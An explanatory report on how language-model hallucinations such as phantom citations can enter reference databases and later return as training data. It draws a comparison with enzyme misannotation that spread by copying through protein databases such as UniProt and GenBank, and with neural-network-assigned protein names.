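# AI-generated errors in reference databases and their return as training data

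## How a model's error can become a reference record and then training data

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes present a false statement, name or source as fact, an error commonly called a hallucination. Many hallucinations stay in the conversation where they appear, but some end up in a reference database, which here means any collection that people or programs consult as a record of fact, such as a protein database, an encyclopedia, a citation index or a register. Developers train later models on text and labels from many of the same collections, so one model's error can become another model's training data. Biologists were already worried about a version of this problem in the 1990s, when software had begun to label genes and proteins faster than people could check the labels.

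A nonexistent paper about schools has gone through most of these steps. In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh and a journal editor, came across a submitted manuscript that cited a 2021 article by Williamson, "Education governance and datafication", which does not exist. Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, describes searching the web for the title and finding it with a different journal and year and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva. The two have written together, but they did not write this paper. On Google Scholar, an academic search engine, a nonexistent paper under the same two names, almost certainly this one, had 43 citations. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. ChatGPT answered that it existed and pointed to a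 journal's web page, but that page only cited the paper. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, but its answers varied with the prompt.

A model that encountered the false record described it as real, but it is much less clear whether a model also produced the original error. The University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) treats the nonexistent article as an example of AI hallucination, yet Tay found papers dated 2019 and 2021 that cite it, and ChatGPT was not released until late 2022. Those papers come from very poor outlets, and their dates may be wrong. The false citations may also come from people who misremembered a title or merged two real papers into one.

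In another case, early in 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. The cited title resembled that of a 2021 preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI, the identifier that publishers assign to a paper, did not lead to the preprint. Brett Duane, one of the dental paper's authors, told Naddaf and Quill (2026) for *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that it was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM [large language model] suggestion". Cabanac reported the error publicly in January, and the journal corrected it in March. Naddaf and Quill mention no other paper that copied the error and no later model that repeated it.

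### The five steps

A full chain has five steps. A model writes something false (production). A person or a program puts it into a document or a submission (entry). Whoever runs the collection lets it stand as part of the record (acceptance). Other people and programs repeat it from there (copying). A later model is trained on it (reuse). Each step has a check that can stop the error, though some of these checks are much weaker than they look.

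Language models produce errors because of how developers train them. Training adjusts a model to predict which words are likely to come next, and a likely sentence may be false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a classification problem, in which every possible output is either valid or invalid. A model that generated only valid outputs could in effect tell the two apart, so where the training data give no way to do that, the model will make errors. The worst case is a fact with no pattern behind it, such as a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data occur there only once, a model whose probabilities match those data will get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong.

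Bibliographic references mix patterns with arbitrary facts, and a model can get the patterns right while citing a paper that does not exist. Naddaf and Quill analyse one such reference, to a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The listed first author does publish on such interventions, the co-authors have worked with the first author, the volume number is plausible for the year, and the false DOI begins like the journal's real ones.

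Later stages of training make the problem worse, because developers tune and compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's co-authors, proposes one point for a correct answer, zero for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for an error. With a penalty of one point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would score better than abstaining only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

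Tool builders can also prevent invented references by having code write them instead of the model. In one design that Tay describes, the software gives every retrieved passage an identifier, and the model cites a passage by writing only its identifier. Code then checks that the identifier exists and fills in the full reference. In Tay's test of 100 references, academic search tools that retrieve real papers and check citations by code almost never invented one. These tools can still cite a real paper for a claim the paper does not make, an error called failed verification.

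When a reference is first entered, the main safeguard is the person pasting it in, and that safeguard is weak. Duane told Naddaf and Quill that the references ChatGPT suggested for the dental paper had been "independently reviewed and verified" by its authors, but one corrupted reference still got through. Editors can catch more. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references. She used plagiarism software to flag odd matches, then checked them by hand.

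In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for references that match no known publication and counted the rise above the level before language models as hallucinations. They estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in manuscripts submitted to arXiv, a large preprint server, pass its moderators and appear on the site. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions after editorial and peer review. These references probably survived mostly because nobody checked them, since arXiv's moderators do not set out to audit reference lists and, according to Tay, peer reviewers rarely do.

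A citation index extracts the references from each paper and tries to match them to works it already holds. When Google Scholar finds no match, it may create a citation-only entry, a record based on the citations alone, without a copy of the work. These entries are useful for the many real books and reports that exist only in print, but they also give nonexistent works a listing and a citation count. Two other indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, appear not to create such entries.

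Copying would stop if everyone opened what they cited, but Tay points to a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of citers read the original. Copying also makes fake references harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues counted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed papers consistently citing a work with that title. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that another large audit counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from four databases, including Google Scholar. A nonexistent paper with 43 citations would probably count as real in both audits.

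### Circular sourcing before AI

People have also turned errors into reference records without language models. In the best-known pattern, someone adds an unsupported claim to a Wikipedia article, a hurried journalist copies it into a newspaper, and a Wikipedia editor later cites the newspaper as the source. The web comic xkcd named this "citogenesis". The claim then has a respectable citation, and a reader who checks it will find that the newspaper does make the claim.

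A made-up reference has also spread through academic publishing. Pieter Kroonenberg, a statistician at Leiden University, tried to find a paper called "The art of writing a scientific article" and discovered that neither the paper nor its journal existed, as Retraction Watch reported in *The "phantom reference"* (2017). Anne-Wil Harzing explains in *The mystery of the phantom reference* that the publisher Elsevier had invented it to show authors how to format a reference. Nearly 400 articles in Web of Science, a commercial citation index, cited it.

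These older cases show that the spread of a false record through papers or web pages doesn't prove that a model wrote it. The difference with language models is that they can produce plausible errors far faster than careless people can.

### Training and retrieval

A later model can take up an error in two ways, and the remedies for them have little in common.

A training corpus, the text or data from which a model learns, usually starts with web crawls, in which programs follow links from page to page and save what they find. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes such crawls, and developers filter them to remove duplicates and junk. Developers then add collections they regard as better than the average web page, typically encyclopedias, books and open-access papers. The Pile, a public corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, included Wikipedia, arXiv and PubMed Central,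 an archive of biomedical papers. ArXiv and PubMed Central are also among the four collections in which Zhao and colleagues found the rise in non-existent references. The Pile is too old to contain that rise, but newer crawls and newer copies of the same archives could contain it.

Training on such text changes the model's numerical weights. Months pass between collecting the text and releasing the model, so a source may have removed a false entry long before a model that learned from it comes out. Deleting the page after training does not change the weights. The developer would have to retrain or modify the model, or filter its answers.

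The other way is retrieval, where the system looks up documents when someone asks a question and answers from them, without any change to the model. This happened when Tay asked about the phantom paper. Retrieval can bring a false page into answers within days of its publication. When the page disappears from the search results, the error generally disappears from the answers too, unless other pages have copied it. A developer can also limit the search to curated sources, but curating the enormous amount of text that training requires is impractical.

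There is good evidence that retrieval repeats phantom references. Experts disagree about whether models also learn them in training, and neither side has tested its view. Zhao and colleagues write that future models will learn today's hallucinations, because models often train on the same open-access collections the team audited. Tay thinks this unlikely for phantom references, because any one phantom makes up far too small a fraction of the training data to influence a model reliably. Tay suggests checking whether well-known old phantoms appear in model output more often than their frequency in the literature would suggest.

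Tay's doubt is persuasive for a reference that occurs a few dozen times in a corpus of trillions of words. It is weaker where copying has multiplied an error across thousands of entries, and weaker still for specialised models. A program that learns to predict protein functions may have one database's labels as its only teaching material, and there a wrong label is no longer a tiny fraction of anything. (Model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, is a separate concern and does not depend on any particular false entry.)

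### Archives and curated knowledge bases

How long an error stays available for reuse depends partly on the kind of collection that holds it. In *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds. An archive, such as the DNA sequence database GenBank, preserves data and their interpretation as of the day of deposit, and checks entries only then. A curated knowledge base is supposed to reflect what biologists know now, so its staff have to keep revising it. Many collections fall between the two.

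The distinction is useful outside biology. arXiv is close to an archive, with moderators who look at a manuscript when it arrives. Wikipedia is close to the other end. Volunteers can revise any article at any time, although there is no guarantee that anyone will look at a given sentence. Google Scholar's citation-only entries fit neither description well, because software infers them from other papers' bibliographies and there is no deposit to inspect.

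An archive has good reason to leave old entries alone, because its job is to show what someone deposited. Users therefore need to know each entry's provenance, meaning where it came from, who or what made it, and on what evidence. According to Pop and colleagues, most biological databases supply plenty of this information, but many users ignore or misunderstand it, particularly when they feed the data in bulk into other software. The information also depends on depositors reporting it accurately, and in March 2025 Pop and colleagues knew of no tool that could recognise computer-generated data. Knowledge bases have a different weakness, because curation by hand becomes impractical as the volume of deposits grows.

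Pop and colleagues do not think errors have greatly damaged computational biology so far. Some errors cancel out, the volume of good data outweighs others, and careful follow-up experiments catch more. But those experiments cost money, and few researchers have tried to measure database errors systematically. Studies of enzyme misannotation (entries that assign an enzyme the wrong function) are among the exceptions.

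### What it takes to show a closed loop

Accounts of AI contaminating its own sources often don't separate the steps involved. It helps to check, in every case, whether anyone has shown that an error entered a reference database, that it was copied, and that a later model learned it.

To show that a model's error entered a reference database, someone has to find the false record and establish that a model produced it, through an author's admission, a label on the entry or a log. The record's style and plausibility are not enough, as the made-up Elsevier reference shows. To show that the error was then copied, someone has to find later records that repeat the same specific error, preferably including an odd detail that two people would not get wrong independently.

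The hardest step to establish is that a later model learned the error from the false entry. The model has to repeat the error with web search switched off, and its training data have to be more recent than the entry. Even then, it may have invented the error independently. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, a paper featured by Digital Humanities Now, examines the Williamson phantom and argues that such references are predictable recombinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. The paper also examines ten AI-written essays on datafication and school governance, and reports an exact match to the most common form of the phantom. The match suggests learning, but if such references are so predictable, a model could produce the same one without having seen it. Stronger evidence would come from comparing models trained with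 and without the false entry, or from an error too unusual for a model to invent twice.

A loop is closed when it has been shown that a model's error entered a record and that a later model learned it. The dental citation meets only the first condition. "Education governance and datafication" has certainly been copied, but its origin is uncertain, and ChatGPT's endorsement of it came from a web search, which doesn't show that the model learned it from training data.

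## Enzyme databases: how automated guesses became entrenched records

Protein databases hold the longest record of errors that spread by copying, and biologists can check a protein's label by making the protein and testing what it does. But most labelling software only compares sequences and is far simpler than a language model, and some of the worst errors began with people. These cases are therefore better evidence of how errors spread than of how language models make them.

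### Labelling a protein by similarity

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its sequence is their order. Machines can quickly and cheaply read the DNA that encodes these sequences, but finding out what a protein does takes experiments, which biologists have done for only a small minority of proteins. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* gives estimates ranging from less than 0.5% to 15% for the share of proteins in UniProt, the most widely used protein database, that have a link to experimental data. Expert curators review the entries in one part of UniProt, Swiss-Prot, while software annotates those in the other, the much larger TrEMBL.

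To label a new protein, software searches a database for similar sequences with a program such as BLAST, which lines up two sequences and scores how well they match. If the best match scores high enough, the software copies its label, called an annotation, to the new entry. The method relies on the fact that proteins with very similar sequences almost certainly descend from a common ancestor and often keep its function.

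Related proteins don't always keep the same function, and enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, are a particular problem. A handful of amino acids in an enzyme's active site hold another molecule and act on it. Changing one or two of these can alter or stop the reaction, even when hundreds of other amino acids stay much the same and keep the overall match high. Biologists therefore distinguish a superfamily, a group of related enzymes that share some of their chemistry, from the families within it, each of which catalyses its own reaction. For example, mandelate racemase and fuconate dehydratase both belong to the enolase superfamily, but the first turns mandelate into its mirror image and the second removes water from fuconate.

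A copied label is much more likely to be wrong when the match is less close. *Interactive tools for functional annotation of bacterial genomes* reports that labels from the closest Swiss-Prot match were accurate for 46 of 47 bacterial proteins when the two sequences were at least 80% identical. Accuracy fell to 85% for matches between 50% and 80% identical, and to 61% below 50%. The one failure among the close matches was a protein that helps bacteria take up the sugar fucose. Its Swiss-Prot match was labeled for other sugars, and that label was probably wrong too, because it seems to be based on *Escherichia coli* proteins that are less than 50% identical.

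This is an example of transitive annotation, in which software or a person copies a label from an entry whose own label was copied or predicted. Pop and colleagues think it is common. They cite a 2017 count in which about 214,000 UniProt proteins had an Enzyme Commission (EC) number, a four-part code for the reaction an enzyme catalyses. Only about 7,000 of those labels came from experiments.

A repeated misspelling can show that database entries were copied rather than written independently. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* (Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis, 2015) reports 99 protein entries with the description "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative". Much of the copying may have happened within one laboratory's pipeline, though, because six of the eight groups of similar proteins among these entries came from a single genome project.

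They also traced a more serious error to an entry for a fungal protein, released in May 2010, that joined part of the nuclear pore (a gateway in the wall of the cell nucleus) to aconitase, an unrelated enzyme. The combination probably arose from an error in piecing together short fragments of DNA. By April 2014, four entries for genuine nuclear pore proteins in other fungi had "aconitase" in their descriptions, although none of these proteins resembles the enzyme.

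In *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?* (2013), Bell, Collison and Lord followed individual sentences through successive releases of UniProt. In 2012, the free-text comments in TrEMBL contained about 26.7 million sentences, only 8,131 of them distinct. More than 8,000 sentences remained in the database after disappearing from the entries where they first occurred. In a subset the team checked, about 30% appeared to be wrong and another 35% inconsistent. Curators had probably removed many of these sentences from the original entries for good reason, but they couldn't remove the copies without a record of where they had gone. *On Patterns and Re-Use in Bioinformatics Databases* (2017) found similar reuse within many other databases, and some between databases.

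### Checking 37 enzyme families

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) measured how many enzyme labels were wrong. The team chose 37 families from six superfamilies, all studied closely enough that biochemists knew which amino acids carry out the reaction. In February 2006 they downloaded four databases: Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL, GenBank's protein collection (NR), and KEGG, which organises proteins by metabolic pathway. A keyword search and some manual filtering left 7,255 sequences labelled with one of the 37 functions. The team excluded vague labels such as "-like" and "homolog", but ignored the words "putative" and "probable" and judged labels containing them like any others.

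Each sequence then had to pass four steps:

1. It had to match the known patterns of the superfamily.
2. It had to match those of the particular family in its label.
3. It had to contain the amino acids that the reaction needs, or close substitutes.
4. Its match to the family had to score at least as high as that of the weakest confirmed member.

The scores came from hidden Markov models, which are statistical profiles of the amino acids that occur at each position in a group of related proteins. A sequence that failed any step counted as misannotated.

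The last step is strict, and a real but unusual member of a family could fail it. But when the team tried looser cutoffs on NR, most of the sequences marked wrong in most families were still marked wrong. The team also searched the literature on 1,155 sequences that had failed and found contrary evidence for only six. After the initial analysis, other researchers characterised 27 sequences in the laboratory, and the four steps had classified 26 of them correctly.

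Swiss-Prot's error rate was close to 0% for most families. In the other three databases, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six superfamilies. Ten of the 37 families had error rates above 80% in at least one database. Rates differed widely even between closely related families. Within the enolase superfamily, the team found no errors among the NR sequences labeled fuconate dehydratase, while 90% of those labeled mandelate racemase were wrong.

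The share of wrong labels among new deposits was also rising. The team sorted the NR sequences by year of deposit and found essentially no wrong labels among those from 1993, but about 40% of those from 2005 were mislabeled.

About 85% of the errors in NR were overpredictions, labels more specific than the evidence supported. Typically the sequence belonged to the superfamily, but nothing justified assigning it to the family named in the label. "Member of the enolase superfamily" would have been correct, though less useful. Careless wording causes similar confusion. Some entries were described as "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", which sounds like one enzyme with two functions, but no such enzyme exists in the superfamily. The phrase is the name of a protein group in Pfam, a database of protein families, and whoever reused it left out that it described a group.

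The NR records do not show where each label came from, so the evidence that copying caused the increase is mostly indirect. For example, one sequence labeled mandelate racemase is almost certainly a fuconate dehydratase, and eleven others that match it extremely closely have the same wrong label. When Schnoes and colleagues mapped all the sequences by similarity and year, they often saw a single early error and, later, a cluster of similar errors around it. Copying is the obvious explanation, but several laboratories using the same flawed method could produce a similar pattern.

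There is firmer evidence of copying for a group of rat proteins. In *Exploring inconsistencies in genome-wide protein function annotations*, Andorf, Dobbs and Honavar (2007) studied protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate to other proteins. Some attach it to the amino acids serine or threonine, others to tyrosine. They trained a program to tell these types apart in humans, but it agreed with only 15% of the mouse labels, which was suspicious because human and mouse kinases are very similar. The labels of 211 mouse kinases came from computational analysis that a curator had reviewed, and 201 of these disagreed with UniProt. The team then found 136 rat kinases whose labels, according to their records, had been transferred from the suspect mouse proteins. The labels of all 136 also disagreed with UniProt.

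Wrong labels were rarely corrected or removed. Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the 1,112 wrong NR entries, chosen at random, and found that 96% still had the same functional label. Three had been corrected, and one no longer had a functional label. GenBank is an archive in which each label belongs to whoever deposited it, so its staff usually can't correct labels themselves.

### How good is Swiss-Prot?

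Even Swiss-Prot contained errors. Schnoes and colleagues found that one soybean sequence labelled glyoxalase I, an enzyme that helps clear a toxic by-product of metabolism, matched none of their enzyme profiles. A laboratory study from 2000 had already shown that the protein is a glutathione transferase, a different kind of enzyme, and that another soybean gene codes for the real glyoxalase I. Both the GenBank entry and the corresponding Swiss-Prot entry were still wrong when Schnoes and colleagues examined them. A few enzyme families in Swiss-Prot also had quite high error rates.

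*Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* cites a 2005 analysis by Artamonova and colleagues that put the error rate of Swiss-Prot annotations much higher, at 33% to 43%. That analysis covered five types of annotation and, according to Bell and colleagues, dealt mainly with the feature table, which describes particular stretches of a sequence. Schnoes and colleagues checked only whether the named enzyme function was right, so both results could be correct.

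The comparison between Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL is good evidence that expert review keeps errors in enzyme function low, since the team applied the same test to the same 37 families in both. But it probably overstates the effect of review, because Swiss-Prot has a disproportionate share of well-studied proteins, whose functions are easier to get right, and all 37 families were already well studied. Review is also limited by the published papers that curators rely on. *Expert curation in UniProtKB* (Poux, Magrane and colleagues, 2014) attributes some Swiss-Prot errors to those papers and others to the curators themselves.

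### An enzyme class tested in the laboratory

The 2009 study used enzymes that biochemists already knew well and data from the early years of mass sequencing. By 2021 TrEMBL had nearly 185 million entries, and curators had reviewed about 0.3% as many. In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) directly tested enzymes from a less familiar group.

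The researchers studied EC 1.1.3.15, the S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases, which use oxygen to convert small acids such as lactate. In 2017, BRENDA, a large enzyme database, listed 1,058 distinct complete sequences in this class. Only 17 had experimental support, and 14 of those came from eukaryotes (organisms such as plants, animals and fungi), although more than 90% of the class came from bacteria. About 79% of the listed sequences were less than 25% identical to the closest of the 17, which is too different to infer with confidence that they have the same function. Every known enzyme of this class contains a particular domain, a recognisable section of the protein, but only 22.5% of the listed sequences had it.

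Rembeza and Engqvist selected 122 sequences from across the class, had the genes synthesised and put them into *E. coli* to produce the proteins. Only 65 of the proteins dissolved and could be tested. The researchers gave each one six acids and measured whether it produced hydrogen peroxide, a by-product of the expected reaction.

Of the 24 tested proteins with the usual domain, 14 worked as labelled. The other 41 tested proteins lacked the domain, and none behaved like a normal member of the class. Six acted on only one of the six acids, whereas true members act on a broad range. The rest were inactive or showed no consistent preference. Further tests revealed four other functions among the mislabelled proteins. Most of these were dehydrogenases, which pass electrons to something other than oxygen.

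The estimate that at least 78% of the class is misannotated is therefore an inference from a much smaller number of experiments. It is roughly the share of sequences that lack the usual domain. An inactive protein might have folded badly in *E. coli*, so failing the test does not prove a label wrong. The inference is still strong, because the missing domain, the low similarity and the laboratory results all support it. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* reports a similar result from a later prediction program, which did not assign the class to 86% of the 2017 sequences.

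By 2019 the class had grown to 1,659 sequences, while the number with the usual domain had fallen by 11. Almost all the growth came from sequences similar to the mislabelled ones, and the estimated error rate rose to 87%. Rembeza and Engqvist conclude that old errors had passed to new sequences.

Explanations of how the errors started are speculative. Biochemists mistook one of the dehydrogenases for an oxidase when they discovered it, and it received an oxidase's number. Another group of errors may have come from an *E. coli* enzyme that researchers first believed to be a glycolate oxidase, in a class that later merged with this one. If so, software multiplied mistakes that people had originally made.

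Rembeza and Engqvist then compared sequences across all of BRENDA with the characterised enzymes in their classes. Nearly 18% of the sequences were less than 25% identical to the closest characterised enzyme, and about 18% lacked the domains of any characterised enzyme in their class. Even among lipases, which manufacturers use in detergents, 54.7% fell below 25% identity. These figures suggest possible errors but don't measure the error rate, since different proteins can catalyse the same reaction and BRENDA may not have recorded every experiment.

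### One error over two decades

*Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase* (Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni, 2013) traces a wrong label from its origin through two decades of databases and papers. The label concerns ureidoglycolate, a molecule that forms when many organisms break down purines, which are components of DNA. Two different enzymes split ureidoglycolate, one releasing ammonia and the other urea.

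The confusion began when two different enzymes received the same name. Yeast researchers called the yeast's urea-releasing enzyme "ureidoglycolate hydrolase" and published its gene sequence under that name in 1991. In 1992 the Enzyme Commission, which classifies enzymes, gave the same name to the ammonia-releasing enzyme from soybean. In October 1993 a Swiss-Prot curator entered the yeast protein under its published name but added the soybean enzyme's EC number and reaction, neither of which appeared in the original paper.

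Automatic copying then spread the error to thousands of related genes. The first experiments on the *E. coli* version did not reveal the error because they measured glyoxylate, which both reactions produce. Another group's paper on the protein's three-dimensional structure gave the reaction listed in the databases. Databases later cited that paper as evidence for the label, the same circular sourcing known on Wikipedia as "citogenesis".

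To settle the question, Percudani and colleagues mixed the *E. coli* enzyme with ureidoglycolate and detected no ammonia. When they added urease, which breaks urea down into ammonia, ammonia appeared, so the *E. coli* enzyme had released urea. An earlier group had reached the same conclusion, yet in mid-2013 most of the databases that Percudani and colleagues checked still had the wrong assignment.

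This case has better evidence of copying than almost any other, because UniProt keeps old versions of its entries. A person made the first error and no later model is known to have learned it, so the case isn't a closed loop in this report's sense.

### Why copying makes errors accumulate

*Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) builds on a probabilistic model that the group published in 2002. In the model, new sequences get their labels by copying from similar ones, each copy may introduce an error, and later sequences may copy that error. The researchers call this spread of errors percolation. The 2002 version used a simple database, while the 2005 version considers databases arranged in levels of differing quality. As Schnoes and colleagues summarise the finding, copying can badly degrade a database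 if its initial errors exceed a threshold.

A much simpler calculation shows why. (It is not Gilks's model, and its numbers are invented for illustration.) Suppose that labels arrive in batches. In each batch, a share *p* copies its labels from the previous batch, and the rest get fresh labels from experiments or careful review. A fresh label is wrong with probability *a*. Copying a correct label to a protein it doesn't fit has probability *c*. If the previous batch had error *e*, the error of the new batch is

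new error = (1 − *p*)*a* + *p*[*e* + (1 − *e*)*c*]

The term (1 − *p*)*a* covers errors in the fresh labels. Inside the square brackets, *e* is the chance that the label was already wrong, and (1 − *e*)*c* is the chance that it was right but didn't fit the new protein.

Let *p* be 0.95, *a* 0.02 and *c* 0.05, so that 95% of labels are copies, 2% of fresh labels are wrong and 5% of copies go astray. If the first batch consists entirely of fresh labels, its error is 2%. The next batch has an error of about 7%. After five rounds of copying, error is 21%, after ten it is 33%, and after twenty it is 44%. Eventually each batch has the same error as the one before. Setting the new error equal to *e* gives the value at which this happens:

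*e* = [(1 − *p*)*a* + *pc*] / [1 − *p*(1 − *c*)] = 0.0485 / 0.0975 ≈ 0.50

With these numbers, about half of all new labels end up wrong, even though no single step is wrong more than 5% of the time. Errors accumulate because the chains of copying are long, with the average label 19 copies away from a fresh one.

If the same 95% were still copies, but each came directly from a fresh, checked label, *e* inside the brackets would become *a*, and the error would be about 7% in every batch. Perfect fresh labels would help far less if copying went on as before, since error would still settle at about 49%. More careful copying that lowered *c* from 5% to 1% would bring the final error down to about 18%.

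In real databases, unlike in this calculation, curators correct some entries, software often copies directly from a well-studied protein, and the chance of a bad copy varies. In the bacterial test above, that chance was about 2% for very close matches and 39% for distant ones. About 97% of the enzyme labels counted in 2017 came from computation, which suggests that *p* could be high, but the count doesn't show how many of these came from other computed labels. The 40% error in the 2005 deposits is well within the range of the calculation, though one round of bad copying could also have produced it.

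### Has it done much harm?

Pop and colleagues think these high error rates have done limited practical harm because errors cancel out, good data are plentiful, and researchers run follow-up experiments. We can partly test each of these reasons against the evidence above.

Copied errors are unlikely to cancel out because they usually point in the same direction. In EC 1.1.3.15, they all added proteins to one class, and most of the errors that Schnoes and colleagues found made labels too specific. Good data also can't outweigh the errors in a class where wrong labels outnumber right ones by more than three to one. Errors could more plausibly cancel out or be outweighed by good data across a whole genome or database, where most labels may be sound.

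Follow-up experiments exposed the errors in EC 1.1.3.15 and the ureidoglycolate enzymes, but researchers had designed and interpreted earlier experiments on the assumption that the labels were right. Percudani and colleagues describe a study of *Coccidioides posadasii*, a fungus that causes dangerous lung disease. The study reported that the fungus's "ureidoglycolate hydrolase" might contribute to the ammonia that helps it cause disease. The enzyme should release urea instead, so the researchers had interpreted their results using the wrong reaction. This is a documented case of a database error misleading medical research, though it isn't evidence that any patient was harmed.

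The best argument for limited harm is that many wrong labels are nearly right. *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases* points out that most of the errors in the 2009 study confused proteins within a family or superfamily, so the labels still gave the correct shape and general function. Such labels are good enough for a rough picture of what a bacterium can do, but not for a company that wants an enzyme for a specific reaction. The argument is also weaker for EC 1.1.3.15, where most of the wrong entries had no detectable relationship to the right superfamily.

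Other papers describe broader damage. Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, cite mislabelled sequences that led researchers to identify the wrong pathogen, and other errors that led to false conclusions about how genomes evolved. These include errors in the sequences themselves and in organism names, which are separate from errors about enzyme function. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* lists wasted reagents and staff time, doomed engineering projects and drug programmes aimed at the wrong target. These fears are reasonable, but the paper presents several of them as possibilities and does not count cases.

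Pop and colleagues are probably right that wrong labels haven't stopped biology from making progress. But the labels could still have caused a great deal of waste, which nobody has measured, and they have clearly done harm in the case of particular enzymes. Because an error can do harm for years before anyone notices, the small number of known cases is only weak reassurance.

### The comparison with language models

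Protein annotations, like language-model text, are much easier to produce than to check. A machine can generate a plausible label with almost no effort, but checking one takes a person or an experiment, so unchecked labels soon outnumber checked ones. Users then struggle to tell checked records from copied ones, and repetition makes an error look well supported.

Overprediction resembles hallucination in that the system gives a specific answer where the evidence supports only a vague one or none. Schnoes and colleagues recommend that annotators label a protein only as precisely as the evidence allows, even if that means stopping at the superfamily. This is much like rewarding a language model for saying "I don't know". Both approaches give users fewer of the specific answers they want.

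The comparison with language models fails in other respects. Similarity software looks up an existing entry and copies its label, which is closer to retrieval than to training. If the source of the label is on record, a curator can correct the original and run the copying again, but a trained language model has no single source to correct. Because the software copies existing labels, its errors are generally names of real functions applied to the wrong enzyme, while a language model can invent a paper or a person. The 50% in the calculation above can't serve as a forecast for language models because it assumes that nearly every new label comes from the previous batch, and developers can keep training on older, human-written text.

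The resemblance is closest for programs that learn protein functions from database labels, including the newer neural networks. Sokolova and Haslinger (2026), in *Predicting Functional Diversity Within Enzyme Families*, warn that such models may learn a database's errors along with the biology. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a small example from an older statistical program, which calculated an enzyme's function from its similarity to labelled proteins. The program put one glutamate dehydrogenase in the wrong class with a probability of 1 because a similar protein had a wrong label in Swiss-Prot. When the researchers corrected that label, the program put the enzyme in the right class.

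## Protein names and functions assigned by neural networks

A protein stays unnamed when similarity software finds no good match for it. By 2022 UniProt contained more than 50 million "uncharacterized" proteins, according to *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*, an announcement from EMBL-EBI, which helps run the database. That year UniProt began filling in the missing names with ProtNLM, a Google Research neural network that had learned from names already in UniProt. UniProt then added the model's names to TrEMBL, where developers of later models can collect them as training data.

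### From sequence to name

ProtNLM works much like a translation program. It takes a protein's sequence, written as a string of letters with one letter per amino acid, and produces a short English name such as "Capsid protein" (a capsid is the shell of a virus). Google trained an early version first on about 30 million unlabelled sequences and then on labelled protein domains from Pfam (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*).

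To name whole proteins, the developers used 231.7 million pairs of sequences and names, covering 153.5 million proteins, from a 2021 release of UniProt (Levy Karin and Steinegger, 2025, *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*). Even in November 2026, Swiss-Prot had only 576,073 entries (UniProt, 2026), so more than 99% of the training proteins must have come from TrEMBL, where software assigns most names.

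In UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), the Google researcher Andreea Gane says that the developers removed or standardised names they considered unsuitable before training. That helps with vague or badly formatted names, but a well-written name on the wrong protein could easily get through. Gane says that the team later set stricter rules for choosing training names, once it better understood where UniProt's names came from.

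An update later in 2022 combined the predictions of several models, some of which also take the name of the organism as input. This makes the system less likely to assign the name "Capsid protein" to a protein that isn't from a virus.

Google ran ProtNLM on 56 million uncharacterized proteins, and UniProt adopted names for about 49 million of them, roughly 85 times as many proteins as Swiss-Prot contains. Bateman and colleagues report that the number of proteins with ProtNLM names had fallen to a little over 28 million by UniProt's fourth release of 2024.

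Part of the fall came from a newer version of ProtNLM, which changed many doubtful names back to "uncharacterized". UniProt's other annotation systems may also have replaced some names, since UniProt uses ProtNLM only where those systems fail. One of them had recently gained thousands of new rules, which produced predictions for over 20 million more proteins. It is unclear how much each change contributed.

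The 2024 figure is now out of date because UniProt has since shrunk. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026) reports that about 126 million entries left the main database in 2025 and remained only in UniParc, UniProt's sequence archive. UniProt had marked another 59 million for removal in 2026, which would leave about 141 million. It made these cuts to remove near-duplicate genomes and make searches easier, not to correct names, but they have probably reduced the number of ProtNLM names again.

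### How often are the names right?

ProtNLM gives each name a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of how probable the name is for that sequence. UniProt leaves out names that score below 0.2, according to *Functional annotation of a divergent genome using sequence and structure-based similarity*. A correct name can have a low score because a protein can have several correct names, and the probability is split among them.

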